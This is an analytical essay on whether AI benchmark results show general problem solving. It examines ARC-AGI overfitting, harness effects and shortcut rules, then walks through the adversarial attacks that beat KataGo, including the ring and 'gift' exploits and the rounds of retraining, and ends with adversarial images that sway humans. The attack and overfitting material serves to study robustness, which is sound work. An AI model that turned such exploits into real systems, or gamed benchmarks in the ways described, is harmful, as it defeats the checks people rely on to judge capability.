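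Some of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, notes that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if the two were the same. Someone could accept that language models have a general kind of intelligence, as a child does, and still deny that they meet any of the stricter definitions of AGI.

### Breadth acquired one area at a time

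The best argument for judging AI by its breadth is that software able to do the work of accountants, teachers and programmers would affect wages, profits and what governments need to prepare for, even if it learned each job inefficiently. Breadth is also relatively easy to check, because testers can give people and machines the same tasks and publish the results without having to measure how much knowledge a system started with.

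The main weakness of defining general intelligence by breadth is that developers can produce breadth by preparing a system for one area after another. In the extreme case, a company could build ten programs, one for each ability on a list, and add an eleventh that passes each question to the right program. The combination might score very well on the ten abilities without being able to do anything its makers had not planned for. Private test questions would not reveal this if they covered the same ten areas.

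Suppose two systems, A and B, can each do 50 office jobs as well as a skilled worker. When the company opens a new department, A needs 10,000 worked examples to learn the work there, while B reads the manual and practises on 20. They would get the same score on a test of the original 50 jobs, but Chollet would consider B far more intelligent.

Supporters of breadth can respond by testing the ability to learn, which both the DeepMind grid and its successor include. If learning is one faculty among ten and a system must do well on all of them, A would fail. If the ten results are added up, as in the Hendrycks score, A could lose at most a tenth of the marks.

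That small penalty may be about right for an employer whose work never changes, since A is as useful as B once trained. But if the work changes every month, somebody has to find and pay for another 10,000 examples each time, so the penalty is much too small.

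## Do high ARC-AGI scores show general problem solving?

ARC Prize designed its tests to measure how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks from very little experience. By late November 2026, the best model scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of the models it has tested. But a developer can also raise a score by training a system on similar puzzles, or by writing software that supplies part of the solution. A system can also solve a puzzle using a rule that would fail on a slightly different one.

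### Training on similar puzzles

Keeping the test puzzles secret stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still generate unlimited puzzles of the same kind and train on those. For example, a short program can demonstrate the rule "keep the largest shape" by scattering random shapes on a grid, deleting all but the largest, and saving the grids from before and after the deletion. Someone who wrote programs like this for 300 rules could also apply one rule after another to make about 90,000 kinds of two-step puzzle.

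According to *ARC Prize 2025*, NVARC won the 2025 competition with the help of generated puzzles and built on the ARChitects' winning entry from 2024. The ARChitects entered a different kind of model in 2025 and came second with 16.53%, about 7.5 percentage points behind NVARC.

Practice on ARC puzzles can raise a model's score considerably without making it a general problem solver. Cognizant's small network, trained only on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reported that a network of almost the same size, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. Both networks are smaller than any version of GPT-2, the 2019 model that failed Marcus's question about frogs.

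Yi-Chia Chen's winning system scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, using open-source AI and no internet connection, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Chen built the system for the competition, while Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 90.0% on puzzles of similar difficulty, is a general-purpose model. Systems with very different purposes can therefore get nearly the same score.

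Outsiders usually can't check what a company's model was trained on, but its outputs sometimes contain clues. ARC Prize sends grids to models as numbers from 0 to 9, each of which stands for a colour in the official pictures (3 is green, for example). *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, reports that models used the right colours for these numbers without being told them. A model that guessed the colours of two numbers would get both right only about once in 90 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain this.

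ARC Prize treated this as evidence of overfitting, meaning that a system has adapted so closely to a test that its score overstates its ability on anything else. The colours suggest that the models had seen ARC material in training, but they don't show that hidden answers had leaked, because the public puzzles and many people's code for solving them use the same colours. A model that had learned the colours this way would still have to work out the answer to a puzzle it hadn't seen.

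A drop in scores after testers changed the numbers would be stronger evidence of overfitting. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary experiments on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 that suggest overfitting to the standard numbers.

High scores on the grid puzzles are also a poor guide to how models do on the games. ARC Prize lists several models that did well on the first two tests and very badly on the third:

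| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

The first two models have almost the same score on the puzzles, but one scores 28 times as high as the other on the games. Different harnesses may explain some of the gap, since the table does not show which harness each model used. The games also require exploration and a long memory, so a low score on them does not prove that a model's puzzle score came from practice. But a model that solves four out of five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can still fail almost completely at an unfamiliar game.

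### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues investigated how often models get a puzzle right without finding the rule its designer intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-format puzzles, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Its designers meant all the puzzles to be easy for people.

The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They received the grids either as images or as text rows of numbers. For each puzzle, a model had one attempt to produce the output grid and explain its rule in words. Some runs also let the model write and run Python code.

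The researchers classified each rule as intended if it matched the one the designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, or incorrect if it did not fit them. One person made the first judgement and another reviewed it. To check how subjective this was, four people independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

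In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for the colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. If two shapes are the same size, swapping their colours changes which one Gemini's rule removes first, even though neither has moved.

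In another puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colour numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. In a row of red (2), green (3) and yellow (4), both rules give green. If the row is green, red, yellow, the middle colour is red, but Claude's rule still gives green. Claude's rule gave the right answer on the test grid, so it would have received full credit on an ordinary benchmark.

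These are the results for models that could use Python:

| Model | Correct answers, text | Share of these with an unintended or incorrect rule | Correct answers, images | Intended rule found, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People who saw the puzzles as images got 73% right, slightly fewer than o3 did with text. About 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 27% of o3's. However, the researchers could not classify the rules for roughly another 19% of the human answers, because the explanations were missing or unclear. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true difference could be a good deal smaller than 20 percentage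 points.

The wording of the rules also suggests a real difference between people and models. People more often mentioned objects, lines and squares, while the models more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers. But the people had seen pictures and the models had received rows of numbers, and nobody has tested whether people who saw only numbers would use the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but reply that others had treated high scores in this text format as proof of humanlike abstraction.

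A model's explanation also may not describe how it found the answer. The output grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined, which is some evidence that the model used that rule. But when the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, only about 55% of the rules they could compare fell into the same category every time.

With images, the accuracy scores understated the models' abstract reasoning rather than overstating it. All three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. For example, they often misjudged the size of the grid, so they got no credit even when they had found the rule.

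Beger and colleagues did not test newer models, so their 27% figure can't be applied to GPT-6 Astra or its successors. ARC-AGI-3 also gives an unintended rule more chances to fail. A player who has misunderstood what a key does will often find out on the next move, or on a later level that uses the key differently. But a player could still reach the end of a game with a wrong rule if nothing in the game contradicted it.

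### Help from people who know the games

A model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, and the harness's developers can build part of the solution into it. For a game about mazes, they could add a program that finds the shortest route. The model would then only have to recognise the walls and the exit, and its score would partly measure the developers' work.

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize and Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness, and that it scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to ARC Prize's technical report, the known game was a variant of tr87, the unfamiliar one was bp35, and Opus scored zero on both without the harness. The model could evidently read the grid and send commands well enough to play. It lacked a good strategy, and the one people had built into the harness did not work on bp35.

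The comparison is suggestive, but most human testers failed to finish bp35. The harness might have helped Opus more on an easier unfamiliar game.

Other harnesses provide only general tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes one that saves every position to a file and lets Claude Opus 5 search the file and write programs to test its ideas. The developers reported 99.95%, whereas ARC Prize had measured 30.16% for the same model. Strands Agents probably used the public games, which anyone can download and which are easier than the hidden ones. Much of the difference may therefore be due to the choice of games rather than the harness.

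The Decoder reports that François Chollet rules out harnesses that developers made for ARC-AGI-3 or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company did not develop for the benchmark and that all its customers can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

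By this standard, it is fair to use a file that stores any conversation, but not a program built on knowledge of how ARC games work. Strands Agents' harness is harder to classify because its search tools are useful for almost any job, but its software also converts ARC's grids to text and keeps the current board in a separate file.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model can write notes and keep them throughout a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can keep using it.

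Astra's best scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, came at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize reported these results for four of the levels, with costs here rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
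| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves, so the software called the model less often. The medium reasoning setting cost almost twice as much as the maximum and scored 24 percentage points lower. The setting made little difference to score or cost with the Provider Adapter.

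Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". There should be little reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the adapter's fuller record of earlier moves may matter more than its preservation of reasoning. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

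The adapter's effect is large, but so is Astra's improvement on earlier models. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that ARC Prize had measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and that her own publication had made the comparison without saying so. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. OpenAI reported 38.3% for Sol when it let the model keep its reasoning, which is a fairer figure to compare with Astra's 99.9%.

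ARC Prize also studied how Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned its observations into compact symbolic models of the games, writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of positions and plan moves. An invented example of this shorthand is "K2 = turn right; door opens if lamps = 3". A player with these rules can work out the result of several moves before making any of them.

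This behaviour is better evidence of general problem solving than the score alone. A system that had memorised a winning sequence would not need to write rules, and one that relied on trial and error would normally use more moves than a person. The notes are weaker evidence of how Astra learned to write them. It could have developed a general way to analyse unfamiliar systems, or it could have practised on many games with similar keys, doors and levels.

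According to Constantin, OpenAI based its talk of an "AGI era" (Greg Brockman's phrase) on the 99.9% score. Greg Kamradt declined to call Astra AGI in ARC Prize's account of the results, which he wrote, but in OpenAI's announcement he called it "a meaningful step change" in performance. The two views are consistent, because a model can be much better at learning games without being able to learn every skill that people can.

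OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, as Constantin reported on 6 September. The ARC-AGI-3 results came from ARC Prize's own tests, and in late November ARC Prize still listed Astra at 99.95%.

### Which score is closer to the truth

There is a good case for the higher score, because human testers could remember why they had made their last move. To put people in roughly the same position as a model in the Standard harness, ARC Prize would have to replace the player after every move and give the new player only the notes left by earlier ones. Few people would expect these players to do as well as one person playing alone.

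Preserving a model's own reasoning also gives it no information about the games. It is more like letting people keep their memories than showing them the route through a maze. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) calls the adapter "OpenAI-specific", but that doesn't make it specific to the test. OpenAI already offered customers both retained reasoning and condensed conversations when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in July.

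The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. It also tests whether a model can decide what to write down, which matters in long projects. But the ranking can depend on the choice of harness. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 percentage points with the Standard harness, but Astra leads by 100% to 97.72% in ARC Prize's table of results. Faisal reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

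The higher score is therefore a more accurate measure of what Astra can do in these games, but even the lower score may overstate how well it would solve other kinds of problems. Every game has a small grid, a few possible actions and levels that build on one another. Developers had known this since ARC Prize previewed the test in 2025 and could have generated thousands of practice games, much as NVARC generated puzzles, although that doesn't mean OpenAI did.

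In the competition, Tufa Labs and Chen used systems built for these games and scored 72.56% and 71.16% on the fully private ones. Both scores are higher than Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness, but the games were different and competitors could design their own software.

The competitors had never seen the private games, so their systems had to learn something new in each one. But the competitors knew the format and had built their systems to learn this kind of game. Under Chollet's definition, what they built in counts as prior knowledge and should reduce the credit for a high score. The same would be true of any practice a company gave its model on similar games.

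In the spring, every model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%. The companies may have found better general methods for exploring and planning, or they may all have trained for the same well-known test. They probably did some of both, and no one can tell from the scores how much each contributed.

### What a fair test would need

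A fair test would let each model use the memory features that ordinary customers get, and report the settings and costs alongside the score. It would bar software that contains knowledge of the games. ARC Prize could still publish the Standard score as a separate measure of how well a model takes notes.

A test of general problem solving would also need a format that developers did not know about when they trained the model. New games in a familiar format are not enough, because a system may have practised on hundreds of similar ones. Once ARC-AGI-4 is ready, ARC Prize could test the September 2026 version of Astra on it without further training. A high score would be much better evidence of generality than another 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Later models would be harder to judge, because their developers would have had time to prepare.

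Testers could check whether a model uses unintended rules by changing details that should not matter. In a grid puzzle, they could give the colours different numbers or rotate every grid. In a game, they could swap the keys or redraw the objects before play starts. Testers should also give the altered versions to people, because some changes might make a puzzle harder for everyone. If people did equally well on both versions but a model did much worse on the altered one, the model probably relied on those details.

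Asking a system to state its rule in words would help, but testing it on more examples would be better. Suppose the intended rule for a puzzle is "return the middle colour", but "return the second smallest number" also fits. A tester could add three more rows in which these rules give different answers. A system that used the number rule would fail all three, whatever explanation it gave, and nobody would have to judge whether its wording matched the designer's.

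## Why superhuman Go programs lose to amateurs

A system can rely on an unintended rule and still play better than any person, until someone finds a case where the rule fails. The Go program KataGo seems to have learned such a rule for judging whether stones are in danger. It is superhuman in ordinary games but falls into a trap that a novice can easily learn to avoid.

### Groups, liberties and capture

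Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and a row of three has eight.

When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Groups of opposite colours often surround each other so tightly that only one can survive. Each player then races to fill the other group's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins. A player who miscounts may think a group is safe and play elsewhere until it is too late to save it.

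### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates how promising each possible move is and how likely the player is to win. At each step, the search follows a promising sequence of moves to a position it has not yet examined, gets the network's estimates for that position, and updates its ratings of the moves that led there. After a set number of steps, KataGo plays the move that came out best.

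KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. Wang and colleagues estimate that the training, spread over many machines, took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. They rate the network without search as about equal to a top-100 European player, and KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move as much stronger than the best humans.

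The search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it relies on the network to evaluate the position at the end of each sequence of moves. If the network rates a doomed group as safe, the search gets the same wrong answer from every sequence that stops before the capture.

### An opponent trained on a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues built their adversary much as KataGo was built, with two main changes. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with a random network and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers first had it play early, weak versions of KataGo. When it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search.

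The first weakness the adversary found was a scoring technicality. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains that the adversary secured one corner, left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were lost and that KataGo had won. But under the computer rules used in most of KataGo's training, an empty area that touches both colours belongs to nobody, so KataGo got no credit for most of its territory.

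This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, though it was trained with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Some Go players doubted that it was a real exploit, because it works only under computer rules. The weakness was also easy to fix. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program.

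The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched version, and it found a weakness that did not depend on scoring. The adversary lets KataGo build a large group that closes into a ring around some of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the ring's liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by responding in time, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

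Wang and colleagues estimate that training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the equivalent of running one graphics processor for six years. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. More search helped KataGo only slowly. The adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo searched a million steps per move, and 72% at 10 million steps, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

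More search helps KataGo, presumably because some of the move sequences it examines then reach the capture. Searching more than about 600 steps per move doesn't help the adversary, which suggests that it wins by exploiting KataGo's misjudgement rather than by searching further ahead.

### A novice beats the program that beats KataGo

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, played the ring adversary twice and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The adversary was at some disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have let it win.

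Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, made the news in 2023 with his unaided win over KataGo. He used the adversary's method to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 search steps per move. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program there, which was based on KataGo. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

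Pelrine also beat the server's program after giving it a nine-stone handicap, so it had nine stones on the board before he played his first. A top human player with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

It is hard to attribute these results to moves that only a computer could find, because a person can learn the method and use it against different programs. The original adversary was much less flexible. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. David Wu, KataGo's author, thought it had memorised particular sequences that suited KataGo's habits. Even so, Gleave and colleagues point out that the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games against such programs.

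### Wu's explanation: counting round a ring

Wu has proposed an explanation based on how KataGo's network processes the board. The network was convolutional, so each layer updated the numbers it held for a point using the numbers for that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore travelled only one point per layer and needed many layers to cross the board.

A network of this kind could count liberties by passing totals along the connected stones. In an isolated row of three stones, the stones at the ends have three liberties each and the middle one has two. One layer brings a total of 3 to the middle stone from each side, and 3 + 2 + 3 gives the correct answer, 8. Later layers do not change it, because there are no more stones beyond the ends of the row. The method also works for a group with branches, since the totals from the branches add up where they meet. (An empty point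 inside a bend touches two stones, but the network could correct for that locally.)

The method fails when a group closes into a ring. Suppose Black has a square ring of 24 stones, seven to a side, with five liberties, all on the outside. The white stones trapped inside have seven liberties. White needs five moves to capture the ring and Black needs at least seven to capture the stones inside, so White wins the race even if Black moves first.

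After 24 layers, a stone in the ring with no liberties of its own has received totals from the whole ring in both directions. Each total includes the same five liberties, so the count is 10. After 48 layers, the totals have gone round twice and the count is 20. The totals don't record which liberties they include, so the network can't remove the duplicates. It compares 10 or 20 with White's seven liberties and rates the ring as safe.

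If a white stone replaces one corner of the ring, the black stones become a chain with two ends. The white stones inside are still trapped, but the count stays at the correct total of five. Wu tried such changes on positions that KataGo had misjudged. Breaking the ring consistently removed the mistake, even when the group inside stayed surrounded. This is good evidence that the closed ring itself causes the error, but it does not prove that the network counts in exactly this way.

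Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The values were similar in layer 25, but a few sets of them differed strongly in layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same sets. They may therefore be involved in the mistake, but the researchers did not show that these sets are used to count liberties.

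A correct method would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu argued that training put little pressure on KataGo to learn one, because large rings whose safety is in doubt probably occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. The exact liberty count would not decide all of those games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are very common, and a few network layers are enough to cover them, so the network can learn to recognise them directly.

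Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation that the limits of convolutional networks and a shortage of examples together caused the weakness. If the shortage is the main problem, training on ring positions should help, while a different kind of network should not have the weakness if convolution is to blame.

### Training on ring positions

KataGo's developers tried the first remedy in December 2022. They started one in every 1,250 of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps per move.

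Wang and colleagues then increased the adversary's training by about half, using newer versions of KataGo as opponents. The adversary won 47% of games against the May 2023 version with 4,096 search steps per move, using a slightly different ring attack. The original adversary had won 97% with that much search. KataGo's own training had therefore made it harder to beat, but had not taught it to judge rings in general.

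The developers kept adding ring positions, including some that online players had found, until these positions made up a few tenths of a percent of practice games. Tseng and colleagues still found new attacks on the versions from December 2023 and May 2024. One of these, the "gift" attack, did not use a ring. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position then forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had treated as dead comes back to life. The gift attack took 6% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

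Wu found that the network's estimates in these positions stayed the same when he changed the repetition rule. He suspected that the network had learned to treat the shape as harmless because it usually is, and that the rule almost never affects the result. The pattern is the same as with rings, though this part of the game has nothing to do with counting liberties.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

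Training a program on known attacks might work better if it includes many different ones. Tseng and colleagues trained the original KataGo to beat the ring adversary, then retrained the adversary to beat the new version, and repeated this nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go.

In each round, the program quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95% of games with 256 search steps per move. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries. But it rarely won 100% of games, even though its opponents played very weak Go, and it remained vulnerable to new versions of the ring attack.

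After the ninth round, the researchers trained a new adversary, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games when the defended program used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when the program used 4,096. The last adversary from the nine rounds took 26% as much computation to train as the program, and it won 42% of games even when the program used 65,536 steps.

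All the adversaries in the nine rounds attacked a ring, but they varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. Learning to deal with one variation gave the program only limited protection against the next.

### A network without convolution

Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer to test whether convolution was responsible. Each layer of a vision transformer can combine information from any two points on the board, however far apart. The researchers trained the program from scratch through games against itself so that it would not copy the mistakes of a convolutional program.

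The new program won two of three games against professionals. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it was just short of superhuman with 32,768 search steps per move. With twice that much search, it lost 78% of games to a ring adversary that had trained against it. A novice could beat the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, but that adversary still won 2.5% of games against the new program when the program used 512 steps per move.

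These are the main results of the new attacks on all three defences, including a figure from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own summary of the work:

| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move by the defended program | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
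| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Stronger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the nine adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

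The table doesn't show which defence is best, because each attacker had a different amount of training. For example, the May 2024 version of KataGo lost more games than the December 2023 version at the same level of search, but it faced a stronger attacker.

The transformer's losses count against the idea that convolution alone causes the weakness. They do not rule out a similar shortcut for counting, since a transformer can also learn a method that works only for common shapes. Tseng and colleagues suggested that the remaining cause was probably self-play. A program that plays only against a copy of itself will rarely face a ring attack, because neither side has learned that the attack works.

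### Evidence since 2024

Later work suggests that self-play is not essential to the weakness either. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two 19-by-19 Go networks trained on a million games between strong human players. One used only convolutional blocks, while the other added a transformer block after every two or three convolutional ones.

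They tested both networks on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The attack's estimated chance of success was 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also better at recognising ladders, another pattern that can stretch across the whole board, with 80% accuracy compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

Neither convolution nor self-play is necessary for the vulnerability, since Tseng and colleagues' vulnerable transformer had no convolution and Ju and colleagues' vulnerable convolutional network was not trained by self-play. In both cases, large rings are rare in the ordinary games that humans and programs play. Rarity is therefore the best-supported explanation, although the mixed network's better result suggests that the type of network also matters.

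The drop from 70% to 24% may overstate the improvement, because nobody had trained the attack against the mixed network. The 2023 version of KataGo had also resisted the original adversary almost completely, until Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further.

KataGo's developers released a new network based on transformers in about August 2026, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. The company promises stronger analysis and "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but gives no results for ring attacks. A fair test would be to train a new adversary against this network. Until someone does, the May 2024 results are reason to suspect that the weakness remains, but don't prove it.

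### A heuristic in place of a general method

KataGo's judgement of large groups is a heuristic, meaning that it works on common cases and fails on others. A beginner can count a group's liberties by tracing the whole group and counting each empty point next to it once, a method that works for rows, branches and rings of any size. KataGo became superhuman without reliably learning to judge large groups as well as someone who follows this method.

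The heuristic was arguably sensible for KataGo, because a network has limited capacity and a more complicated count would have improved the result of perhaps one game in 1,000 while making its play somewhat worse in the rest. People use shortcuts for the same reason, but a person who doubts a quick estimate can count the liberties one by one. KataGo can only check an estimate by searching further, and that search relies on the same mistaken estimates until it reaches the capture.

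The case therefore undermines the inference that a program with superhuman average performance correctly understands the basic concepts of its task. It does not show that KataGo understands nothing about Go, since KataGo judges almost all other positions better than professionals do. The weakness may also be fixable. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training against attacks might make new ones take too much computation to find, and Tseng and colleagues proposed ways to generate a wide variety of attacks for this training with less computation.

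The case is also weak evidence about whether any current system is AGI, since KataGo was never a candidate.

Ordinary use would probably not have exposed the problem. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo and used it to analyse their games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either the passing rule or the rings before their adversary did.

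## Are people robust, and do stronger models become so?

Nobody has searched a human player for blind spots as thoroughly as Wang and colleagues searched KataGo. If people have comparable weaknesses, losing to a well-prepared attacker cannot show that a system lacks general intelligence. A separate test of robustness would be unnecessary if AI systems always became harder to fool as they became more capable.

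### Image changes that shift people's judgements

The best evidence about people comes from vision, because researchers can compute an adversarial image on a neural network and then show it to a person. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, did this with 38 people and photographs from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. They altered each photograph so that ten networks would classify it as the other category in its pair, and kept only the alterations that fooled all ten. To make the networks more like human vision, they blurred the input to some of them away from the centre, as the eye does.

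The alterations changed colour values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could see them, but someone with plenty of time would generally still name the right animal or vegetable. In the experiment, each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that interrupted further processing. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

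A change of this size might cause mistakes simply by making the picture worse, so the researchers also showed photographs with the same alterations added upside down. These were just as strong but no longer lined up with the animal. People made more mistakes with the original alterations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect size was 0.66, meaning the average difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary.

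The same images reduced the accuracy of neural networks far more. Elsayed and colleagues tested two networks that they had not used to design the alterations. These networks classified 85% to 95% of the images correctly with the flipped alterations but only 6% to 17% with the real ones, a drop of 72 to 89 points. The comparison somewhat favors people, since both networks were closely related to the ten that the researchers had attacked, and the human brain is not. Still, a difference this large is hard to explain by that similarity alone.

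In another part of the experiment, neither answer was right. A participant might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the category the alteration favoured more than half the time, so the alterations had biased their choices rather than just confusing them. The bias was statistically significant in their faster answers but not in their slowest third.

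Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. Participants were wrong 13.5% of the time with the real alterations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. Some of this difference may be because the real alterations covered parts of the animal that people needed to see.

### Smaller changes and longer looks

The main experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues avoided that problem by using much smaller changes, of between 2 and 16 levels out of 255. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given thing. In one version of the test, with 389 people, participants might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one altered to shift networks' classifications towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers then asked which copy looked more like a cat.

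People's answers leaned in the direction the researchers had predicted. With the smallest change to the images, participants gave the predicted answer on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network that had played no part in designing the images did so on 85.3%. The human effect size was about 0.18, and the bias grew as the changes got larger.

This is good evidence that people are sensitive to the same patterns as the networks, but not that the patterns can fool them. A person who picks the more cat-like omelette still knows it is an omelette. The effect on people is only about one extra choice in 50, whereas the networks change their answer altogether. When participants only had to say what an altered photograph showed, they made relatively few mistakes even with the largest changes.

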